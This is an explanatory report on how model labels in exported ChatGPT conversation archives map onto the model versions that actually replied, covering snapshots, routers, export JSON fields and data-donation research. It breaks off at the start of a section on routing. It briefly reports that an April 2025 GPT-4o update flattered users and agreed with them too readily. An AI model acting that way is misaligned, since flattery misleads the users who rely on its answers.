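# Model labels in exported chatbot histories and the model version that actually replied

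## What a chat archive is, and what "the model" can mean

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, lets most of its users download a copy of their past conversations. In the download, a reply carries a short label for the model behind it, such as "gpt-4o". Take an archive that holds two replies, one from 20 April 2025 and one from 26 April, with the label "gpt-4o" on both. The natural reading is that one model wrote the two of them, and it is almost certainly wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates: the company began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April, finished on the Friday, and started to withdraw it the following Monday because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The reply of 26 April came from the new version, the reply of 20 April from an older one. (The "almost" is for a few people. OpenAI tries a candidate model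 on a small number of users before launch, and one of them might have had the new version already on the 20th.)

The label was correct on both days. It stands for a name, and in between OpenAI had put a different version behind the name.

### The archive, and why people donate it

An export archive is a file of a user's past conversations that a chatbot service provides on request. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes two ways to get one from ChatGPT. A signed-in user can request an export under "Data controls" in the settings. Anyone with a consumer account can also request one through the company's Privacy Portal, which is the route for people who can no longer sign in. The export can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link for a request made in the settings expires after 24 hours. The ZIP file contains a viewer page that opens in a browser, along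 with the conversations and their model labels in JSON, a plain-text format that programs can read easily.

Members of Business, Enterprise and Healthcare workspaces cannot export their own chats, and at universities the export function is off until an administrator turns it on, as OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* explains. Exports also omit chats that the user has deleted, so a month with no chats may mean that the person stopped using ChatGPT or that they deleted that month's chats.

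Data donation is research in which people export their own histories and give them to researchers. In Europe it rests on Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right to see the personal data a company holds on them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) relied on that right in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. They recruited 300 people through a crowdsourcing site, paid each of them five dollars for their conversations, and collected about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026.

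Karnam and colleagues wanted donated histories because the alternatives are poor at showing change. People under-report in surveys. ShareGPT, an earlier collection, holds isolated conversations that users chose themselves. WildChat, which is far larger, comes from a chatbot service whose users know in advance that others will see what they type, and nearly 95% of them have only one conversation in it. Karnam and colleagues' donors had been active for 714 days on average, long enough to span several generations of models. Researchers can sort the replies in such long histories by model label and compare them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) does this for medical questions, using the histories of 1,252 donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

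### Four things people call "the model"

Before anyone compares models by label, it helps to pull apart what the word covers.

- The menu name is the product name that a user picks in the interface, such as "GPT-4o" or "GPT-5 Thinking".
- The model slug is the short machine-readable label that the service stores with a reply, such as "gpt-4o".
- A snapshot is one fixed set of trained model weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that turn a prompt into a reply), usually with a date to identify it.
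- The deployed configuration is everything that shapes a reply: the snapshot, the system prompt, memory, tools, reasoning effort and serving software.

In the last definition, "system prompt" means the instructions that the provider places before the user's conversation, normally hidden from the user. "Reasoning effort" means how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

A slug looks more technical than a menu name, and researchers sometimes mistake it for a version number. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's export files let the research team recover "the exact ChatGPT model (e.g., gpt-5)". *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of publicly shared chats from five services, describes ChatGPT's labels as "model version identifiers". Both descriptions are accurate if "model" means a menu entry, such as GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which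 is specific enough for many studies, but not if it means a snapshot. By OpenAI's count, GPT-4o went through five major updates between its launch in ChatGPT in May 2024 and the start of May 2025, so one menu name stood for at least six versions in a year. The date of a reply does not always identify the version either. On 29 April 2025, OpenAI had moved free users back to the older GPT-4o overnight but had not yet moved paying users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

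The difference between a model's name and a snapshot is easier to see in the programming interface (API) that software developers use than in the chat window. In the API, "gpt-4o" is a pointer to a dated snapshot. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Does choosing GPT4o as a model for an Open AI assistant*, which asks whether that choice always brings the latest version, a contributor listed three snapshots, from May, August and November 2024. The pointer led to the August snapshot, although the November one was already out. Developers can also request a specific snapshot by its date.

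Developers did not have that option for the GPT-4o inside ChatGPT, which had the API name "chatgpt-4o-latest". OpenAI's reference page, *ChatGPT-4o*, explains that snapshots let developers keep using a specific version, but the only snapshot it lists is "chatgpt-4o-latest". The model behind a newer name, "chat-latest", also changes over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four updates to the snapshot that name points to between 24 June and 24 November 2026.

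The form of a model name doesn't show whether it always refers to the same version. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic's naming guide for the Claude models, "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the latest dated snapshot, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same form, is a single snapshot that the company has committed not to change.

One snapshot can also run in several configurations. Late on Sunday 27 April 2025, before it began withdrawing the new GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce its flattery. A reply from that Saturday and one from early on the Monday would share a slug and a snapshot but be written under different instructions. Reasoning effort can change as well. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* reports that in January 2026, while shortening the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem, the company cut one setting by mistake. It restored that setting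 on 4 February, and the menu name stayed the same throughout.

Memory can make the configuration differ from user to user. ChatGPT saves details from one conversation for use in later ones, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found traces of these saved details in the exports of 80 donors. The same snapshot may therefore receive quite different text when two people type the same question on the same day.

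Anthropic's commitment to fixed weights has similar limits. The company notes that the software around the weights can change, including the classifiers that screen messages for safety and the sampling step that picks each next word, and that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Providers also sometimes give a particular configuration of a model its own name. In November 2026 OpenAI added "gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare" and three similar names to its API, each for an existing model paired with software for clinical questions. So different labels do not prove that the weights differ either.

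### How a new version can keep the old name

A company can change a chatbot's manner a lot in a week without building a new model, because training happens in two stages. In pre-training, the expensive stage, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. This produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, and a company can redo this stage without repeating the pre-training.

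OpenAI describes its post-training in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A signal may represent correctness, helpfulness, safety, or whether users like the answer. The choice of signals and their relative importance shape the model's final behaviour.

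Each GPT-4o update involved new post-training, often combining many small adjustments that OpenAI had tested separately. Two snapshots with the same base model and name can therefore answer the same question differently, because the second round of training rewarded something that the first did not. The April 2025 update, for example, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. An update can also change the facts available to the model as well as its tone. The January 2025 update moved GPT-4o's training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024.

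### The model you asked for and the model you got

A single name can refer to several things, and the model a user selects (the requested model) may also differ from the one that replies (the serving model). Software called a router may choose which model replies to each message.

GPT-5 reached ChatGPT in August 2025 as what OpenAI called a single auto-switching system. A user who leaves it on automatic is letting the router choose the model. The export format partly reflects this. A conversation has a default model slug, which is a label for its model setting, and *Data models*, the documentation of an independent tool for reading exports, lists "auto" as a possible value.

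People who do choose a model can still get replies from another one. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in September 2025 that the service may send a sensitive or emotional message to a different model, for that message only, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Usage limits can also change the model. From May 2025, free users who used up their allowance of GPT-4o got GPT-4.1 mini instead. When OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models on 11 March 2026, conversations that had used them continued automatically on newer models, so one thread can contain replies from two models even if the user never changed a setting.

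### What would entitle anyone to say that the model changed?

Suppose someone reading their own archive, or a researcher reading a few hundred, finds that the chatbot is warmer or quicker to refuse in the later part. Suppose too that there are enough replies to make chance an unlikely explanation, since the same snapshot can answer the same question differently on two tries. What would justify saying that the model changed?

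Taken strictly, the claim is that a new snapshot replaced an old one under the same name. It has four rivals:

- The user changed, for instance by writing at greater length or more personally, and the replies followed suit.
- The topics changed, so that a person who once asked about code and now asks about a divorce would see a new tone even from frozen weights.
- Another model replied, because a router, a usage limit or a retirement put it behind the message.
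- The configuration changed, and the same weights ran with a new system prompt, a fuller memory or a shorter thinking time.

Some people who complain that "they changed the model" mean the last of these, and their complaint is reasonable because users may not be able to tell a new system prompt from a new snapshot. The difference matters to someone who wants to know what caused a change or to test the old behaviour again, because a provider can reverse a prompt in an evening, while a snapshot rollback in April 2025 took about a day.

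Changes in users and topics can also explain differences between model labels, and people who are annoyed with a chatbot tend to give these explanations too little weight. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that conversations combining a personal disclosure with a concrete request grew over three years to a fifth or more of use. Karnam and colleagues found that programming's share of conversations was 52% smaller under GPT-4o than under GPT-3.5, while roleplay's share nearly tripled. Comparing the average reply under those two labels therefore also means comparing different mixes of programming and roleplay.

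Two replies can differ because the requests differed, even when the snapshot is known to have changed between them. OpenAI's dates make it almost certain that different versions wrote the two replies of April 2025. But if the user asked for a recipe on the 20th and advice about quitting a job on the 26th, the dates cannot establish that the second reply was effusive because of the new version.

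## Which model fields the archives contain

Extracting model labels from a ChatGPT export to compare replies takes some care. The file has at least two fields for a model label. They can disagree, and either can be empty. The file also contains replies that the user abandoned and would not see on reopening the chat.

### How ChatGPT stores a conversation

Until early 2026, an export had all of a user's conversations in one file, conversations.json. The file is a list with one record for each conversation. Each record has a title, a creation time, a last update time, and a "mapping" field that holds the messages.

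The messages form a tree. *Data models* describes the mapping as a set of nodes, each with an identifier, the identifier of its parent (the node before it) and a list of its children (the nodes after it). The first node is empty, and the others normally contain one message each. In a simple conversation no node has more than one child, so the tree is a chain. If the user edits a message, the edited version starts a second branch, and the old version stays in the file with its replies.

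Regenerating a reply, by asking ChatGPT to try again, should create the same kind of fork, with two replies under one user message. *Data models* mentions only edits, though, so a researcher who depends on regenerated replies should regenerate one, request an export and check whether both replies appear.

A field named "current_node" points to the last message of the active branch. To rebuild the conversation, a program starts there, follows the parent links back to the first node, and reverses the order. The script in *How to Download All of Your ChatGPT Chats*, whose example is an export from September 2026, works this way. If "current_node" is missing, the script takes every node in chronological order, which mixes in abandoned replies.

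Following the current branch is the right method for rereading a chat, but it leaves out the other branches. Those may contain the cleanest comparison of models in the archive, because two replies to exactly the same message may have different labels.

One request can produce separate nodes for reasoning, a call to a search tool, the tool's output and the reply. *Data models* lists more than a dozen content types and a "weight" field, which is zero for messages that the user doesn't see. Counting labels over all nodes would therefore overcount any model that reasons at length or uses many tools. Counting one final, visible reply per turn is safer.

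Timestamps are in Unix time, the number of seconds since 00:00 UTC on 1 January 1970. A message may have no timestamp, and the conversation's creation time then gives only the earliest date the message could have.

### A short record, line by line

The archives contain two model fields with similar names. "model_slug" is in a message's metadata, a group of fields that describe the message. "default_model_slug" can appear on both a message and the conversation as a whole. A user's record in the forum thread *Questions about the JSON structures in the exported conversations.json* has both fields on one message, each with the value "gpt-4o".

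The record below is invented. It leaves out the text of the messages and several fields that have nothing to do with models.

```
 1  {"title": "Tomato soup",
 2   "create_time": 1761003000.0,
 3   "default_model_slug": "auto",
 4   "current_node": "n4",
 5   "mapping": {
 6     "n1": {"parent": null, "children": ["n2"], "message": null},
 7     "n2": {"parent": "n1", "children": ["n3", "n4"], "message": {
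 8       "author": {"role": "user"}, "create_time": 1761003000.0,
 9       "metadata": {}}},
10     "n3": {"parent": "n2", "children": [], "message": {
11       "author": {"role": "assistant"}, "create_time": 1761003006.0,
12       "metadata": {"model_slug": "gpt-5", "default_model_slug": "auto"}}},
13     "n4": {"parent": "n2", "children": [], "message": {
14       "author": {"role": "assistant"}, "create_time": 1761003071.0,
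15       "metadata": {"default_model_slug": "auto"}}}}}
```

Line 1 is the title. The number in line 2 converts to 23:30 UTC on 20 October 2025, when it was still the afternoon of the 20th in San Francisco but already the 21st in Berlin. An error of even an hour can put a reply on the wrong side of a model update, so it is best to keep times in UTC and convert update dates to match.

Line 3 gives the conversation's default as "auto", the automatic setting. Line 4 marks n4 as the end of the current branch, and line 5 opens the mapping.

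Line 6 is the empty first node. Lines 7 to 9 are the user's message, which has no model label because a person wrote it. The message has two children because the user asked for the reply again.

The first reply (lines 10 to 12) came six seconds later, with the slug "gpt-5" and the default "auto". The two values can differ because the slug belongs to the reply and the default belongs to the setting.

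The second reply (lines 13 to 15) is the one on the current branch, and it has no model slug. The correct entry is "unknown" because, with the setting on automatic, the service could have used a different model from the "gpt-5" recorded for the first reply.

Some programs might instead fill the gap with the conversation's default. Here that would be "auto", which is easy to spot. If the default were "gpt-4o", the finished table would show a believable label that the file never attached to the reply, and readers wouldn't notice the substitution.

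Such gaps are expected. Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, a guide to converting exports into a common format, specifies that programs should copy the model slug "if present", and *Data models* lists null (an empty value) as a possible value for a conversation's default model.

Some exports may have a third field, "resolved_model_slug". In spring 2026, LyraHalewick reported in *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days* that they had selected GPT-5.5 Thinking. In the export, the default model slug was "gpt-5-5-thinking", but the resolved slug was "gpt-5-4-thinking" on every message.

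"Resolved" suggests the model that the service settled on. If so, this would be the most useful of the three fields, but there are reasons for caution. Neither *Data models* nor Portable AI Memory lists it. LyraHalewick did not quote the ordinary model slug, so we can't tell which of the two labels it would have matched. Another user in the thread saw the same message labelled GPT-5.5 in the Android app and GPT-5.4 in a browser, and suspected a display error. Both users later found that GPT-5.5 was showing again. OpenAI's support staff took up the case but did not explain the cause in the thread.

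Model labels also appear outside the conversations. *ChatGPT Export Format*, a companion page to *Data models*, describes a settings file that lists the last model used on each kind of device, for example "gpt-4o" on the web and "gpt-4o-mini" on an iPhone. Because the file keeps only the latest value for each kind of device, it can't fill in the labels of older replies.

### What OpenAI documents and what users worked out

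OpenAI has published very little about these fields. Its help page *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* gives the name of the conversations file. Another page, *Data Export*, lists the fields of one minor file, the file of shared links, which contains an ID, a conversation ID, a title and an anonymity setting. The help pages do not list the fields of the conversations themselves, so they do not define the mapping, the current node or the slugs. OpenAI says the viewer page in recent exports includes explanations of the files. Those explanations are worth reading before trusting an outside description.

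The rest comes from people who opened their own files. The forum thread *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html* opens with a user asking whether the structure of the mapping is documented anywhere, and the replies are mostly code. In *ChatGPT Export Data organization has changed ... again, with no documentation*, another user opened files in a text editor and found that audio recordings and images now shared the extension ".dat".

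These sources are good evidence that a field exists, because several people independently wrote programs that ran on real exports and look for the same names in the same places. They are much weaker evidence for what a value means, since the author of a parser (a program that reads the export) sees the same string as everyone else and has to guess. For instance, *Data models* describes the conversation's default model slug as "Model used" but gives "auto" as an example.

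### Labels that named a tool

There is no official list of slugs either. In the undated thread *Seeking Comprehensive List of Model Slugs Used in ChatGPT*, a developer asked for one to estimate usage costs from an export. The only person who replied added one label and half-remembered another. Several labels in the thread contain the name GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, so the labels must date from that month or later.

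| Slug | What the name refers to | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002-render-sha | An older developer model, plus "render" and "sha", which name no model | March 2023 or later |
| text-davinci-002-plugins, gpt-4-plugins | A model family and a tool: plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT use outside services | March 2023 or later |
| gpt-4-browsing | A model family and a tool: web browsing | March 2023 or later |
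| gpt-4o | A menu name, here on an image tool's message | September 2024 |
| gpt-5 | A menu name | August 2025 or later |
| auto | A setting (default field only) | 2026 |
| gpt-5-5-thinking, gpt-5-4-thinking | Menu names (default and resolved fields) | April and May 2026 |

The label in the first row causes the most trouble in old archives. OpenAI offered the model "text-davinci-002" to developers before ChatGPT existed, but in ChatGPT the longer label marked ordinary replies from the model listed in the menu as GPT-3.5. A search for "gpt-3.5" in a 2023 archive will miss those replies, and anyone who takes the label literally will attribute them to the wrong model.

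Labels that name a tool create a different problem. "gpt-4", "gpt-4-plugins" and "gpt-4-browsing" may all have run on the same weights with different tools and instructions, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the labels whether they did. In the previous section's terms, the labels distinguish deployed configurations but don't identify the snapshot. A study that treats them as three models could mistake the effect of search results for a difference between models.

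The convention was different by September 2024. *Questions about the JSON structures in the exported conversations.json* includes a record from that month, if the user did not alter the time along with the identifiers. The message contains an image made by DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator at the time, but its model slug is "gpt-4o", presumably the chat model that called DALL-E. The author field contains the tool's name, "dalle.text2im", and the role "tool". A program that groups messages by slug and ignores the role would attribute the image to GPT-4o.

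A chart of labels over time can change because OpenAI changed its naming. If "gpt-4-browsing" disappears from an archive, the person may have stopped searching the web, or the service may have started recording searches differently. Other fields, such as the author's role and the content type, are a better guide to tool use.

The name "GPT-4o" is also ambiguous. When OpenAI retired the text model, it said in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that ChatGPT's voice and image features used a similar base model but were different models, and would continue. A "gpt-4o" label on a voice transcript would not be enough to show that the text model wrote it.

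### A file format that keeps changing

In February 2026 OpenAI split the exported conversations across several files. Martian Software announced support for the new files, named conversations-000.json and so on, in *ChatKeeper 2026.02.048-adventure (Adventure Build)* (2026), the release notes for a program that turns exports into readable documents. The developer, Marty, dated the change to mid-February in the *Decoding Exported Data* thread and warned that it might be why other people's scripts had stopped working.

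Some exports still contain a single file. OpenAI tells users to look for conversations.json, but says larger exports may contain numbered files instead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects statistics on AI, has an upload page for ChatGPT histories that accepts three layouts: the old single file, a single file inside a folder named "personal/conversations", and numbered files for large accounts. A program written for only the first layout may stop with an error. It is worse if a program opens one numbered file and ignores the others, because it will run normally but analyse only a fraction of the person's history.

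On 4 June 2026, Martian Software's *ChatKeeper 2026.06.001-adventure (Adventure Build)* (2026) reported a new internal structure in the exported files and a field that was now empty, without naming the field. Three weeks later, the developer had found that the newest exports left out the model's reasoning, generated images and the messages that answered image requests, according to an update to Martian Software's *ChatKeeper 2026.06.003-adventure (Adventure Build)* (2026). He reported this to OpenAI as a bug. In July he could still confirm that images and the responses that went with them were missing from his own exports and at least one other user's.

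For a study of model labels, the missing replies matter more than the missing pictures. The missing replies belong to requests for images, so if a person made most of their images under one model, an export from the summer of 2026 will understate how much they used that model. Two people with identical habits could seem to differ because one requested the export in May and the other in July. A donation study that collects files over several months should record the date of each export. Martian Software advises users to keep their older exports, since no program can restore what the new ones leave out.

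### Whether old labels stay the same

A chat from 2024 might appear in an export made that year and in another made in 2026, after OpenAI had retired the model. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the model labels in two such copies.

OpenAI says that conversations that used GPT-4o or other retired models default to their newer equivalents "going forward". The natural interpretation is that a newer model writes the next reply and the old replies keep their labels. But OpenAI was answering users who asked what would happen to their chats, and it does not mention stored labels.

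The two slug fields could also behave differently when a model is retired. A message's model slug describes a reply that has already been written, so there is no obvious reason for the service to change it. The conversation's default is a setting, which a retirement changes. An old conversation might therefore have "gpt-4o" on its replies and a GPT-5 model as its default, and sorting whole conversations by the default would file it under a model that did not exist when the replies were written. This is a guess about how the software works, but it is reason enough to sort by the label on each reply.

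A person could check whether the service rewrites old model labels in their own account by comparing two exports, one from before 13 February 2026, when GPT-4o left the menu for most users, and one from after. They would match the messages by identifier and compare both fields. A label that changed from "gpt-4o" to a newer name would mean that the service rewrites its records. A label that became empty would be harder to interpret because the format also changed in June. The program in *Open-source tool for improving ChatGPT data exports* already compares two exports and picks out new or changed conversations, although its developer does not mention checking model labels.

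Until somebody does this on more than a few accounts, a researcher with a late export is assuming that the labels have not changed. The assumption is reasonable, but a paper that depends on it should state it.

### Claude and Gemini

LLM Conversations Viewer's *Supported Formats*, the documentation of a program that displays histories from several chatbots, describes a Claude export as a chronological list of messages, with no model label on the messages or the conversation. Each conversation has an identifier, a name and two dates. Each message has an identifier, its text, a sender ("human" or "assistant") and a date.

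Exports from Z.ai, a Chinese chatbot service, are among the most detailed. LLM Conversations Viewer shows a reply from one with a machine-readable model label, a readable name ("GLM-4.6") and a count of the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model read and wrote.

Claude's export files appear to have no model field. A model name there could have been more informative than one in a ChatGPT export, because Anthropic fixes the weights behind many of its model names. The only evidence that the field is missing is one outside developer's description, and Anthropic could add it at any time, so it is still worth searching a few files for the word "model" when working with Claude histories.

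The model fields in Google's Gemini exports are the least certain of the three. Google exports Gemini activity through Takeout, its export service for all Google products, and LLM Conversations Viewer doesn't support that format. Researchers who want to compare Gemini models should inspect sample files before recruiting participants, and should plan on having only dates to identify the model.

A reply's date rules out any model released later, unless the person was an early tester. That leaves the models the service offered that day, and Claude's menu has usually had several. The date alone can't show which one the person picked, or whether they changed models halfway through the conversation.

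A file that combines histories from several services needs a way to show why a model field is empty. For a Claude reply, an empty field means the service did not export a label, but for a ChatGPT reply it may mean the label was missing from that record or somebody removed it later.

### Losing the labels after the download

Researchers can also remove the labels when they process the exports. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 36 American undergraduates learned to work with ChatGPT. The students uploaded their full exports, which contained 10,536 messages in 1,631 chats between December 2022 and January 2024. After anonymisation the dataset had only five fields (user ID, session title, session identifier, time and text), so any model labels in the exports were lost.

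The paper is about students, so the loss matters little for most of its questions. But Ammari and colleagues also coded ChatGPT's own behaviour, including how it apologised, corrected itself and disclosed the limits of its knowledge. GPT-4 arrived in March 2023, near the start of the period, so some students may have used it while others stayed on GPT-3.5. If one student got more apologies than another, the dataset can't show whether they were using the same model.

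The paper is more precise about the model that sorted the messages into categories than about the one in the students' chats. The team used GPT-4o for the sorting, and the paper reports the snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, and the month of use. That is good practice, but the chat model's version is easier to overlook because researchers see that model as part of the data, while they treat the model that does their coding as an instrument and record its version.

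The labels may also be hard to recover. Ammari and colleagues kept no link between the participants and their donated histories, to protect the students' privacy. Unless the original files survive somewhere, the team can't ask a particular student for a new export and add the missing field. The team plans to release the dataset, and anyone who uses it will lack the field too.

Ready-made scripts can cause similar problems. One script in the *Decoding Exported Data* thread, which other users adapted, keeps only the author and the first part of the text from each message, so the model slug and the time of the message are lost. The script then sorts conversations into monthly folders by the date of their last update. A chat that began in April 2025 and got one more message in June goes into the June folder, including its April replies. This is fine for a personal backup, but it would make the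 output unsuitable for studying the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

More careful converters still keep only part of the record. Portable AI Memory copies the model slug and the links between messages, but its mapping omits the default model slug, so readers can't tell whether the person or "auto" chose the model. LLM Conversations Viewer keeps the model label but follows only the current branch, so it leaves out regenerated replies and their labels.

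A research team can avoid these problems with little effort. For each message, it can save the identifier, the parent's identifier, the role, the time in UTC and every field whose name contains "model_slug", and for each conversation, the default slug and the current node. These fields reveal far less than the message text, which these studies keep anyway. The team could keep the original ZIP instead, but according to *ChatGPT Export Format* it also contains the person's email address and phone number, which is a good reason to delete it after copying out the labels.

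## Automatic routing between models

Since August 2025, a router has chosen the model for many messages, so a research team can misread the model fields in an export even if it saves all of them. Researchers may credit a reply to the wrong model. A less obvious problem is that the router sorts messages by content, so the messages each model receives are not a representative sample of what people wrote. A model's average can therefore change even if the model does not.

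### The GPT-5 router of August 2025

*Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI's launch post of 7 August 2025, describes a system made up of a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them for each message. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the tools an answer would need, and anything the user writes about how to answer. For example, a user who adds "think hard about this" gets the reasoning model. The chosen model writes the reply unless the user has reached a usage limit, in which case a smaller "mini" version of that model replies instead.

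OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released the same day, calls the fast model gpt-5-main, the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking, and their smaller versions gpt-5-main-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI introduced these names, which look like slugs, as labels for the system card, and an export may use others. The slug "gpt-5" on a reply doesn't establish which of the four models wrote it.

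Which model replied can matter a good deal. OpenAI tested the models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The reasoning model was right 55% of the time and had a hallucination rate (confident false answers) of 40%. Its mini version was right only 22% of the time but had a lower hallucination rate, 26%, presumably because it declined to answer far more often. A user switched to the mini version after reaching a usage limit might have concluded that GPT-5 had become less knowledgeable and more cautious.

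The router also changes over time because OpenAI continuously trains it on when users switch models, which replies they prefer and how often the answers are correct. For example, if many users manually switch to the reasoning model for tax questions, the router may start sending tax questions there from the start. The fast model would then get fewer hard questions, so its average reply might look better even though its weights hadn't changed.

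The router broke on the day GPT-5 launched. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for a good part of launch day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that OpenAI was adjusting the decision boundary, which determines which model each message goes to. Anyone who compared replies from 7 August with replies from 9 August could have correctly found that GPT-5 had become smarter, but by Altman's account the cause was the router.

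Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes* reported that later that month ChatGPT gained these three modes, and that users could see which model had written a reply by hovering over the Regenerate button. Choosing a mode did not fully turn off routing. BleepingComputer's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress* describes tests in which a user could select GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, and still get a reply from the thinking model. So even when a conversation's default model slug is a specific model rather than "auto", a researcher can't assume that this model wrote every reply.

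### Safety routing

In September 2025 OpenAI also began to reroute messages that its system judged sensitive or risky, even if they were easy to answer. In a statement of 28 September, which Willison reproduced, Turley described this safety routing as a test in which the system might switch temporarily, in the middle of a chat, to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for such topics.

A chat with GPT-4o could therefore contain a GPT-4o reply, a GPT-5 reply and then another from GPT-4o. Even if each reply is labelled correctly, the later GPT-4o reply might have continued in GPT-5's tone, because a chatbot model normally receives the earlier conversation along with the new message. For a study of tone, it is safer to exclude GPT-4o replies that come after a switch, or at least to analyse them separately.

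OpenAI has described the trigger in more than one way. A company blog post from earlier in September presented the routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". The Decoder pointed out that Turley's "sensitive and emotional topics" was a wider category. It also reported that users had found what seemed to be a second destination, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", for messages that might be asking for something illegal. Without the actual rule, a researcher can't tell from an archived message whether the router would have moved it. The test also has no public start date, and some replies from September 2025 may already come from another model, so a baseline for GPT-4o should end before that month.

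Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying users were angry. They could not turn the routing off, and it was hard to see when it happened. By October, some replies had a note, "Used GPT-5", with a short explanation that ChatGPT sends some sensitive conversations to models that take extra care with them. For OpenAI's help page on the note, this report relies on a forum user's quotations in a thread that Diana (2025) began, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*. According to the quoted text, the note is "the source of truth" about which model handled a message, and what ChatGPT writes about its own identity can be mistaken.

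The note is the closest thing to an official record of a reroute, but a participant in Diana's thread complained that the mobile app did not show it at all and that on a computer it appeared only when the user hovered over a small icon. Users may therefore have been rerouted several times without noticing. The note also gives a menu name, "GPT-5", which by then covered several models.

In the forum thread *GPT-5 Used Despite Selecting GPT-4o*, a user reported that the model menu still showed GPT-4o while replies in the same chat had the GPT-5 note. The menu kept showing the requested model after the router switched to another, and the note identified the model that replied. The user also thought the marked replies were more filtered and less spontaneous. That impression may be right, but the user could see the labels while judging the tone, which could have influenced the judgment.

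OpenAI also changed which model received messages that showed signs of acute distress. It first sent them to reasoning models and later to GPT-5 Instant. In a support document that BleepingComputer quoted, it wrote that GPT-5 Instant now handled them just as well. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives 3 October as the date of an update to how the default model handled distress. Two rerouted messages from the autumn of 2025 could therefore have gone to different models, or to the same model before and after an update.

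This period ended for GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026. GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking left ChatGPT the same day, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

### Forty-eight captured interactions

Rerouting shows up in the stored labels only if the model slug records the model that replied. If the slug records the requested model instead, a rerouted reply in a GPT-4o chat is still labeled "gpt-4o". OpenAI hasn't said which model the slug records, and the best public evidence comes from a user with the pen name Lex.

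On 28 September 2025, Lex examined 48 ChatGPT interactions and the technical data that accompanied the replies for *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025). Lex had used GPT-5 on its automatic setting. In the rerouted cases, one field showed that an automatic switcher was on, and another, "auto_switcher_race_winner", had the value "autoswitcher". The model slug was "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name OpenAI had not documented.

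The rerouted messages that Lex described were mild. One was a pleased remark addressed to "Nexus", Lex's name for the chatbot, and another asked how the language model's view differed from Nexus's. Two requests to shorten a reply went to different models. gpt-5 answered "Distil that last reply for me", while gpt-5-chat-safety answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me".

The value "gpt-5-chat-safety" is good evidence that the model slug could record the serving model, at least in the data that ChatGPT sent to Lex's device. Lex had not selected that model, so a field that recorded only the user's selection could not have contained it. Lex used another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, to parse and analyse the data, but the raw data is public, so other people can check Lex's reading of it.

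Lex's write-up is much weaker evidence about what triggers the router. All the messages came from one account, and Lex chose them. The write-up does not give the number of rerouted messages, so the rate can't be compared with anyone else's. Lex treats the two requests to shorten a reply as a controlled test, but this compares only one message with another, and the second adds both praise and a personal name. The requests also came at different points in a conversation. The earlier messages could explain the difference if safety routing takes the type of conversation into account, as the GPT-5 router does. Chance or some feature of a system that OpenAI was still testing could also explain it. A proper test would repeat each wording many times after the same earlier messages.

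Lex was also angry at OpenAI. Lex called the evidence "irrefutable", accused the company of punishing adult users for harmless affection, and suggested that it may have broken Australian consumer law. Lex could still have copied the field correctly, but the anger is more of a problem for the choice of examples and for Lex's confident account of how the classifier works, which Lex could only infer from the outside.

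The name "gpt-5-chat-safety", like the old label "gpt-4-browsing", doesn't show whether the model had its own weights. It could have been ordinary GPT-5 with stricter instructions.

The main limitation for research on archives is that Lex captured live data. The export has a field of the same name, but OpenAI may fill it differently, for instance by replacing an internal name with a menu name. Lex's messages also went to GPT-5, so we can't tell from them which slug a rerouted message in a GPT-4o chat would get. People who saw the "Used GPT-5" note in such a chat could help settle this by looking up the same reply in their export. If the reply has a GPT-5 slug, the export records the model that replied, at least for that kind of switch, and if it has "gpt-4o", the export records the model requested. A few dozen such replies from different accounts would be better evidence than the field's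 name.

### How a router can make a model look better

Even if the export records the serving model, a researcher who keeps only the replies with the slug "gpt-4o" may not be able to tell whether GPT-4o changed. An invented example shows why.

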